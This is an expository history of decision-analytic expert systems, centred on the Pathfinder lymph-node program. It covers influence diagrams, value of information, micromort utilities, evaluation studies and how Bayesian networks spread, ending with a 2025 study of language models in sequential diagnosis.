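Ronald Howard and James Matheson (1981) devised the influence diagram, which adds decisions and preferences to a belief network. Circles are chance nodes, which represent uncertain variables as they do in a belief network. Rectangles are decision nodes, which list the available actions. A diamond is the value node, which gives the utility of each combination of the outcomes that matter to the decision maker. Some diagrams also use a double circle for a quantity fully determined by others, such as a total cost.

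An arrow's meaning depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance node means the same as in a belief network, and an arrow into the value node means that the decision maker cares directly about the node at the other end. An arrow into a decision node represents what the decision maker will know when choosing.

Henrion and colleagues illustrated influence diagrams with a patient who may need heart surgery. The two decisions are whether to have an angiogram (an image of the arteries) and whether to operate. Arrows run into the surgery decision from chest pain and the angiogram's result, but not from coronary artery disease, because nobody observes the disease directly. Life-years, quality of life and cost feed into the value node. Surgery affects life-years because it changes the risk of a heart attack and can itself kill the patient.

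To solve the diagram, a program works backwards from the last decision. For each combination of chest pain and test result, it calculates the probability of disease, finds the expected utilities of operating and not operating, and keeps the higher one. It then averages these values over the possible test results to get the expected utility of having the angiogram. The patient should have the angiogram if this figure, after allowing for the cost of the test, is higher than the expected utility of deciding without it.

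An influence diagram fits one decision, but an expert system has to advise on many. In *From knowledge bases to decision models*, Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992) discussed an airline deciding whether to replace a smoking engine or try to repair it on the aircraft. The right numbers depend on the time until departure, the spare parts at that airport and the other demands on the mechanics. Builders can add a few such factors as parameters, but they cannot foresee every option and circumstance. Wellman and colleagues proposed storing general knowledge and having the program assemble a new diagram for each case. Limited computing time can also make a complete normative analysis impossible, as Horvitz conceded in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. Influence diagrams therefore work best where similar decisions recur, as they do in pathology.

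### Should Holmes drive home?

Adding a decision node and a value node turns the alarm network into an influence diagram. The decision node represents whether Holmes drives home and has an arrow from each neighbor's call. The value node has arrows from burglary and from the decision. No arrow runs from the alarm to the value node, because Holmes cares about the noise only as a sign of a burglary.

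As an invented example, suppose driving home costs Holmes 10 and prevents a loss of 10,000 if there is a burglary. If p is the probability of a burglary, staying has an expected loss of 10,000 × p, so he should go whenever p is more than 1 in 1,000.

| What Holmes knows | Probability of burglary | Expected cost of staying | Cost of going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 1 | 10 | Stay |
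| Two calls | 0.16% | 16 | 10 | Go |
| Two calls and the earthquake report | 0.06% | 5.9 | 10 | Stay |

After the two calls, Holmes should go home even though there is almost certainly no burglar, but after the earthquake report he should stay. No cutoff lets the rule-based version of the example reproduce both choices, because its CF for burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99 when the right choice changes from going to staying. If Holmes had only 5,000 to lose, the threshold would be 0.2% and he should ignore the two calls as well, with no change to the probability tables.

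The same calculation gives the value of information. Suppose Holmes has received both calls and is about to leave, but could turn on the radio first. He has about 1 chance in 780 of hearing an earthquake report. If he hears one, he stays, and his expected cost falls from 10 to 5.9, a saving of 4.1. If he doesn't, the probability of a burglary hardly changes and he leaves as planned. The value of the radio is therefore 4.1 / 780, or about 0.005.

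This value is tiny, although the report would lower the probability of a burglary by almost two-thirds. Information is worth something only if it might change the decision, and this report very rarely would. Knowing for certain whether there was a burglar would be worth almost 10, because it would nearly always save Holmes the drive.

### Pathfinder's utilities

Pathfinder's builders needed a utility for every pair of diseases, one that the patient has and one that the pathologist reports. Some misdiagnoses do little harm. For example, a patient with a viral infection who is diagnosed with cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. But misdiagnosing Hodgkin's disease as mononucleosis is often fatal.

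It was difficult to measure both mistakes on one scale. Asking people to put a price on a risk, then scaling the price in proportion to the risk, leads to absurd results. Someone who would accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death for $1,000 would agree to be killed for $10 million. Howard therefore treated price as proportional to risk only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000. Beyond some level of risk, no amount of money is enough. He called a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort.

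Bharat Nathwani, the project's expert pathologist, supplied the utilities. He said how much he would pay to avoid various risks of death, and his median answer implied $20 per micromort. This figure is rough because the risks he was asked about, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, were mostly above the range where Howard's rule holds, and his answers fitted the rule only to within a factor of two.

For minor outcomes, Nathwani said how much he would pay to avoid them. Paying $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, for example, equals 5 micromorts, or a utility of 0.999995 on a scale where healthy life is 1 and immediate death is 0. For major outcomes, he imagined having the disease and being offered a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly. His utility was set by the risk of death at which he no longer cared whether he took the pill, which is a practical use of the third of von Neumann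 and Morgenstern's conditions.

This scale makes very different risks comparable. For a patient with a 1-in-1,000 chance of syphilis, antibiotics whose harm is equivalent to 5 micromorts are worthwhile if leaving syphilis untreated is at least as bad as a 0.5% chance of death.

Some 60 diseases make about 3,600 pairs. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) reported in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* that grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook reduced these to 1,296. Building most of the remaining utilities from shared parts, such as the harm of delayed treatment, removed more than 80% of the direct questions. The work still took about 60 hours, compared with about 85 for the belief network.

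### Whose utilities count?

The builders thought the utilities should be the patient's, because a pathologist only provides information. An expert's preferences differ from the patient's. Heckerman and Nathwani noted that specialists like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment, since this helps research, and that they worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. Nathwani tried to exclude these concerns by imagining himself as the patient, but the utilities were still those of one unusually well-informed man.

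A patient's preferences can change which diagnosis is best to report. Heckerman and colleagues described a patient with a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. Waiting is dangerous if the patient has Hodgkin's, but the treatment is severe and likely to leave the patient sterile. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that missing Hodgkin's carries a loss of 200,000 micromorts and treating it unnecessarily a loss of 10,000. Reporting mononucleosis then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 200,000 = 20,000 micromorts, and reporting Hodgkin's has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000, so reporting Hodgkin's is better. A patient who badly wants children might put the loss from unnecessary treatment at 50,000. The expected loss from reporting Hodgkin's would then be 45,000, and reporting mononucleosis would be better.

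Pathfinder's recommended diagnosis could change significantly when its builders replaced one patient's utilities with another's. Assessing each patient's utilities would have solved the problem in principle, but the builders judged it far too slow and expensive. They therefore had Pathfinder show the probability of each disease without recommending a diagnosis, and left the choice to the patient and the doctors. They hoped that patients and doctors would one day work through a shared decision model.

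This was a real retreat, because the program meant to demonstrate decision theory in medicine did not make the central decision. The reason for it still supports the theory's main point. If the best report depends on what the patient wants, a program that gives everyone the same answer applies one set of values to all of them. The builders could see this only because they had written the utilities down separately.

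### Choosing what to observe next

Pathfinder used its utilities to recommend which feature to look for next under the microscope. For each possible result of observing a new feature, it calculated how much expected utility it would gain by switching from its current diagnosis to the best diagnosis given that result. The average of these gains, weighted by the probability of each result, is the feature's value of information. Pathfinder subtracted the cost of the observation, converted at $20 per micromort, and recommended the feature with the highest net value. A $200 test therefore had to be worth more than 10 micromorts. If no feature had a positive net value, the program suggested stopping.

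A full analysis would consider every plan of the form "look for this, and if it is present, look for that", and the number of such plans grows exponentially. Pathfinder analyzed only one step ahead, as if the pathologist would make a diagnosis right after the next observation. Gorry and Barnett introduced this shortcut in 1968.

The shortcut can miss observations that are useful only together. Suppose that Holmes's neighbors leave messages in two separate mailboxes. A message from Gibbons alone would raise the chance of a burglary to 0.09%, and one from Watson alone to 0.02%. Neither would send him home, so checking just one mailbox is worth nothing. But both together would send him home, and checking both mailboxes is worth about 0.11. A program that looks only one step ahead would never recommend checking either.

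Gorry and Barnett found that the shortcut did not greatly reduce the accuracy of their heart-disease program. The evidence for Pathfinder was weaker because its builders had not run a similar experiment and reported only that its questions nearly always impressed their expert.

Pathfinder's advice on what to observe was much less sensitive to preferences than its diagnoses were. Heckerman and colleagues replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude scheme that gave 1 if the true and reported diseases were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. This scheme treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary cancer treatment as equally bad, yet the recommended observations were often similar. The builders suggested that utilities matter less here because the recommendation also depends on a feature's cost and how much it reveals. The comparison was informal, but it gave them a reason to use one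 person's utilities for everyone when recommending observations.

### The apple orchard experiment

Henrion and Cooley (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, tested the two approaches on the same problem, diagnosing and treating root disorders in apple trees. Waterlogged soil, cold and the fungus *Phytophthora* can all damage the roots, and damage from water or cold makes fungal infection more likely. A fungicide can control moderate infections. A plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years supplied the knowledge.

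The decision-analytic system began with the choice of whether to use the fungicide. Henrion, in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, described first working out the total cost to the owner in dollars, then adding only what seemed likely to affect the choice. The levels of damage were defined exactly, so that "temporary damage", for instance, meant a 25% loss of fruit in the current year. The expert first described each probability in a phrase such as "a toss-up" or "unlikely" and then chose an approximate number. The network had about 30 variables, and its initial structure took about a day to work out.

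The rule-based system had no model of costs. It recommended treatment if its rules suggested the fungus was present, and its builders adjusted it until it agreed with the expert as closely as possible. The influence diagram was somewhat larger and took somewhat more effort to build, but it could handle a wider range of cases.

When the influence diagram was tested on eight typical orchard cases that the expert had written, his estimates of the fungicide's value were sometimes far higher than the model's. In one case, treatment was barely worthwhile according to the model. Going back through the reasoning convinced him that the model was right, whereas a system tuned to agree with him would have reproduced his mistake.

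That is a good example of what the normative approach promised, but it involved only one expert and one problem. Nobody checked whether the model's advice saved more trees or money, and an expert can be talked out of a correct intuition. The model's results were also not always robust to changes in its probabilities. Henrion found that when weather records pointed to cold damage but nobody had reported any, raising one of the expert's probabilities from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the chance of cold damage from 33% to 67%. Errors of this kind are most likely to reverse a recommendation when two actions have nearly equal expected costs, which is also when choosing the wrong one adds least to the expected cost.

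Kalagnanam and Henrion later measured the benefit in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*. They asked expert mechanics how they would find a fault in a motorcycle engine, how likely each part was to fail, and how long each part took to test. The best strategy is to first test the part with the lowest ratio of testing time to probability of failure. If one part takes ten minutes to test and has a 50% chance of being at fault, and another takes two minutes and has a 20% chance, the mechanic should start with the second. This strategy found faults in 14% less time on average than the mechanics' own rules, because it combined what they knew more effectively. It had a built-in advantage because it was optimal for the mechanics' estimates, but the result held up when Kalagnanam and Henrion allowed for errors in those estimates.

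## Tests on Pathfinder and the spread of Bayesian networks

Pathfinder was a much larger test of the normative approach than the orchard and motorcycle experiments. Heckerman, Horvitz and Larry Fagan of Stanford began the project in 1983 with Nathwani of the University of Southern California. The program eventually covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, most of them visible under a microscope. General pathologists find lymph nodes difficult to diagnose. Heckerman and colleagues cited a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas in which specialists had to change as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

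### From rules to simple Bayes

The team did not favor probability at first. Its first version of Pathfinder used purely logical rules, which could not represent uncertainty. The program also went through its rules in a fixed order, and Nathwani was frustrated by questions irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. The team then considered fuzzy decision theory, which handles vague terms such as "rare", but specialists disagreed on what the terms meant. One called Sternberg-Reed cells (a sign of Hodgkin's disease) rare if a 4-square-centimeter section contained one to five of them, while another used a range of one to ten. Four specialists agreed on exact definitions instead.

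The second version used Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets evidence support a set of hypotheses as a whole without dividing the support among them. The team simplified the theory so that each finding supported individual diseases and left the rest of its support uncommitted. In the final form of this scheme, a finding's support for a disease was the probability of the disease given that finding alone, and the program combined findings with the same formula as MYCIN's parallel rule for positive CFs.

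This scheme had two serious faults. It counted a disease's prior probability again with every finding, as MYCIN did when its experts gave levels of belief. It also ignored evidence against a disease. Even a finding that ruled out the disease gave it zero support, which left its score unchanged.

Nathwani was nevertheless satisfied with the program's diagnoses. The researchers then realized they could treat his numbers as probabilities and programmed simple Bayes as an alternative. One day they switched methods without telling him. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Heckerman (1988) told this story in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* and followed it with a formal test, because researchers at the first three workshops on uncertainty in AI had argued that the choice of method hardly affected large systems.

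### Does the method matter?

Heckerman took 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis repeated. A resident examined the slides and recorded every salient feature. Nathwani saw only the resident's list and gave a probability for each disease. He then saw the three methods' results, in random order and without labels, and could revise his probabilities. The gold-standard diagnosis was the one with the highest expected utility under his final probabilities. Heckerman dropped two cases because Nathwani found the lists confusing and two of the methods had given every disease a probability of zero.

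The loss in the table is the average harm to the patient, in micromorts, from receiving the program's diagnosis instead of the gold-standard one.

| Method | Matches with the gold standard (of 24) | Average loss (micromorts) | Nathwani's rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes, highest expected utility | 17 | 811 | 8.52 |
| Simple Bayes, likeliest disease | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood updating, likeliest disease | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
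| Dempster-Shafer scheme, highest score | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

For the average patient, the Dempster-Shafer scheme led to a loss almost 10,000 micromorts greater than simple Bayes did, which is equivalent to about an extra 1% chance of death. This difference refutes the claim that the method doesn't matter. But it is weak evidence about Dempster-Shafer theory itself, since Heckerman described the scheme as the work of novices and offered it as a warning.

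The comparison with certainty factors is much closer. Odds-likelihood updating, which stood in for them, matched the gold standard as often as simple Bayes and had the same average loss. Nathwani rated simple Bayes higher, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). Heckerman and colleagues later summarized the experiment as showing that simple Bayes was more accurate than the certainty-factor model. That is fair if accuracy means agreement with the expert's beliefs, but there was no difference in the decisions. Quite different degrees of belief can lead to the same action, which is why Clancey and Cooper had found something similar when they rounded MYCIN's numbers.

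In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani even preferred the odds-likelihood results. Both methods count related findings as if they were separate, which makes simple Bayes overconfident. Odds-likelihood updating makes an extra independence assumption that tends to flatten the differences between diseases, partly offsetting this error. Heckerman calculated the likelihood ratios from Nathwani's probabilities of findings given diseases, because Nathwani found the ratios much harder to judge. The certainty-factor results might have been worse if an expert had had to supply CFs directly.

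The tests gave little support to the decision-theory half of the normative program. Choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility saved only 20 micromorts compared with choosing the most likely disease, and the difference was not significant. By the time the program made its diagnosis, the resident had recorded everything salient, and in 20 of the 24 cases 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so preferences made little difference. They might matter more earlier in a case, when a pathologist is choosing what to look for, but Heckerman left that stage out so that it would not affect the comparison.

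### Are dependencies worth modeling?

Simple Bayes still ignored dependencies between lymph node findings. In certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the sinuses, the channels between them, are partly or completely destroyed. A belief network can represent such dependencies, but Nathwani could not draw one for the whole field. Heckerman therefore invented the similarity network, which *Update on the Pathfinder Project* by Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989) describes.

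The expert first draws a graph linking diseases that are easily mistaken for each other. For each link, he draws a small belief network containing only the features that help tell those two diseases apart. The network for the mixed-cellularity and interfollicular subtypes of Hodgkin's disease needs just three features. A program then merges the small networks into one large one, which is valid for the whole field if the graph connects all the diseases and a few technical conditions hold.

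Heckerman and Nathwani compared the resulting program with the simple-Bayes version on 53 referred cases, taken in sequence. A community pathologist entered the features, and Nathwani again used her list of them to supply the gold standard.

| | Simple Bayes | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the program | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent on the similarity network | 0 | 35 |
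| Hours spent on probabilities | 40 | 39 |
| Average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Matches with the gold standard (of 53) | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |

The belief network had more than four times as many probabilities, yet Nathwani supplied fewer. A second device, the partition, let him group diseases for which a feature had the same probabilities, and the program filled in the other 61,118 probabilities. This strongly counters the old objection that realistic probability models require too many numbers.

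The extra work took 35 to 40 hours. At $20 per micromort, the reduction in loss was worth about $6,000 per patient, so Heckerman and Nathwani calculated that even at $400 an hour the work would pay for itself after three cases. That calculation rests on few cases, because the simple version's whole loss came from the six in which it disagreed with Nathwani, at an average of about 3,000 micromorts each. The difference in losses had a significance level of 0.08, compared with 0.007 for the difference in ratings.

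Only part of the improvement came from the dependencies. The ratings differed by more than 1.5 points in 15 cases, and the belief network did better in 12 of them. The pathologist had observed features that depended on each other in only three of those 12. In five others, the network helped indirectly by letting Nathwani answer easier questions. For example, he could say what color the cytoplasm of a large cell would be for each type of cell, without averaging over the types in his head. In two cases, he had learned more since building the first version. An earlier test had shown that certain cell clusters appeared in diseases where he had said they never did, and he had spent a year watching for them.

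A more basic limitation is that Nathwani supplied the knowledge, the utilities and the gold standard. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the program was at least as accurate as its expert, but they measured how closely it reproduced his judgment of a written list. Any improvement on his judgment would have lowered the program's score, so the test was poorly suited to a system meant to correct experts' errors.

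The researchers did not use the patients' true diagnoses as the standard because doing so could hide differences between the two versions. Specialists tend to recognize a disease at once and then report the features that confirm it, so both versions do well with the features they report. Non-specialists misread some features and overlook others. In a separate study that used the true diagnosis as the standard, these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions. The better model was therefore of little use to a pathologist who could not reliably identify the features it needed as input.

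### Pathfinder in practice

The team turned Pathfinder into a commercial product, Intellipath, which the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling in 1988. It came with a videodisc of images to help users recognize features. About 200 pathologists were using it by 1992. Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, reported several hundred systems in use worldwide, with models for lymph nodes and 18 other types of tissue.

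The best evidence of practical benefit comes from a trial that Nathwani and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (1997). Nineteen pathologists diagnosed 30 slides on which two experts had agreed. Ten used Pathfinder for the first 15 slides while the other nine worked without it, and then the groups switched.

| | First 15 slides | Last 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
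| With Pathfinder | 35% correct | 44% correct |
| Without Pathfinder | 27% correct | 37% correct |

Overall, the pathologists' accuracy was 40% with Pathfinder and 32% without it (P = 0.02), and the advantage was similar in both halves. Those who started with Pathfinder did no worse after they stopped using it. They may have learned from it, or the later slides may have been easier.

An improvement of eight percentage points is useful, but users still got most of the diagnoses wrong. Pathfinder was much better than the pathologists at combining features into a diagnosis, so many of the remaining errors probably came from misidentifying the features. The trial compared diagnosis with Pathfinder to diagnosis without any program, so it cannot show that probability works better than certainty factors would have. Pathfinder's own expert led the trial, and nobody outside the team seems to have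 published a trial of Pathfinder or Intellipath.

### Can a computer do the calculations?

Even with good probabilities, a large network may be too slow to use. Gregory Cooper, who had worked with Clancey on the MYCIN experiment, proved that exact inference in an arbitrary belief network is NP-hard. According to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, this means computing time grows exponentially with network size in the worst case, though some classes of network are much easier.

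Judea Pearl of UCLA had found a fast algorithm for networks with at most one path between any two nodes, such as Holmes's alarm network. If Mrs. Gibbons might also phone because she felt the earthquake herself, there would be two paths from earthquake to her call, one of them through the alarm, and Pearl's algorithm would no longer apply directly. One remedy is to solve the network twice, once assuming an earthquake and once assuming none, and average the answers, weighting each by the probability of its assumption given the evidence. In *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, Suermondt and Cooper studied how to choose which nodes to fix in this way. The choice matters because the number of runs doubles with every yes-or-no node, so ten of them require 1,024 runs. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they proposed a heuristic that finds a small one.

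Pathfinder largely avoided the problem because a lymph node rarely has two diseases in the same place, which left only about 60 possibilities to compare. General medicine is harder. QMR, a program for internal medicine, covered 4,000 findings and 600 diseases, which could occur in any combination. Its builders had used their own scoring scheme. Heckerman, Henrion, Horvitz, Cooper and others translated QMR's 40,000 links between diseases and findings into a belief network called QMR-DT, using the noisy-OR to keep the probability tables small.

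Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, tested three models on 20 difficult published cases with diagnoses established at autopsy. The noisy-OR model came closest overall. A model equivalent to MYCIN's parallel rule greatly overestimated the probabilities because it could not let one disease explain away the evidence for another. For a patient with four diseases, it gave 43 of the 50 leading candidates a probability above 50%, while the noisy-OR model did so for five diseases and simple Bayes for none. This is stronger evidence against the certainty-factor rule than the Pathfinder comparison, since patients often had several diseases and the models were judged against autopsy diagnoses rather than the opinion of the expert who built the model.

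The noisy-OR model was unreliable, however, ranking the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th in three cases. It was also slow, taking up to three hours per case on a Macintosh, while the other two models took less than a second. No practical exact method was available for cases with so many findings, so Heckerman and Shwe estimated the probabilities by drawing 70,000 to 100,000 random samples.

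### How Bayesian networks spread

Researchers founded the Workshop on Uncertainty in AI in 1985 largely because the AI mainstream regarded probability as impractical, according to Haddawy. It grew into an annual conference that also drew statisticians and decision scientists. By 1999, papers on vision, robot navigation and language routinely used methods from the conference. Haddawy credited Bayesian networks, more than any other development, for practical systems that could handle uncertainty.

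The Pathfinder team deserves only part of that credit. Pearl developed much of the theory, and his *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) was the first book on the subject. That year, the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an exact method that groups variables into clusters and passes probabilities between them, which made many networks with multiple paths between variables practical to use. Spiegelhalter had also worked on a medical system for indigestion in Glasgow, and a Danish team built Munin, a network for diagnosing muscle disorders. The Pathfinder researchers added an explanation of where certainty factors went wrong, tools for building large networks with an expert, and unusually careful measurements of whether the effort was worthwhile.

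Heckerman, Horvitz and Breese also brought the methods into widely used software. They had founded a company, Knowledge Industries, to apply Bayesian networks to problems ranging from sleep disorders to jet aircraft failures. According to a profile of Heckerman (Microsoft, 1999), Microsoft's chief technology officer read his dissertation on similarity networks and recruited all three for the company's new research division. Their group developed the technology behind the help system in Office 95 and Office 97, as well as troubleshooters that asked Windows users questions and suggested repairs.

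Horvitz also worked on Vista, which helped NASA flight controllers monitor the space shuttle's propulsion systems. It listed possible failures by likelihood and, separately, by how critical they were. MYCIN's *Pseudomonas* rule had not separated the two.

The next step was to rely less on experts. Finding the probabilities was usually the hardest part of building a network, and learning them from data became one of the most active areas of research in the 1990s. An expert's estimate can serve as a starting point. Suppose he puts the probability of a symptom at 20% and gives his opinion the same weight as ten observed patients. If 36 of the next 90 patients have the symptom, the new estimate is (2 + 36) / 100, or 38%. Researchers also wrote programs that learned which arrows to draw in the network.

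### Weighing the cost of tests in 2025

Language models have since removed much of the need to collect probabilities from specialists. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), including Horvitz, blamed that need for the limited adoption of the earlier normative systems. They turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which a doctor or a program had to ask for each piece of information and pay for each test. Twenty-one general physicians, working on the 56 newest cases without reference books or colleagues, were right 20% of the time at an average cost of $2,963. OpenAI's o3 model was right 78.6% of the time across all the cases, but at an average cost of $7,850. When the researchers had o3 play a panel of doctors, one updating the probabilities of the leading diagnoses and another challenging expensive tests, it scored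 79.9% for about $2,400. In one case, o3 alone ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431, while the panel first asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer and got the right answer for $795. The panel was weighing the value of information, though it did so in words and did not calculate expected utilities. The scoring also treated every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, and because none of the patients was healthy, the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.
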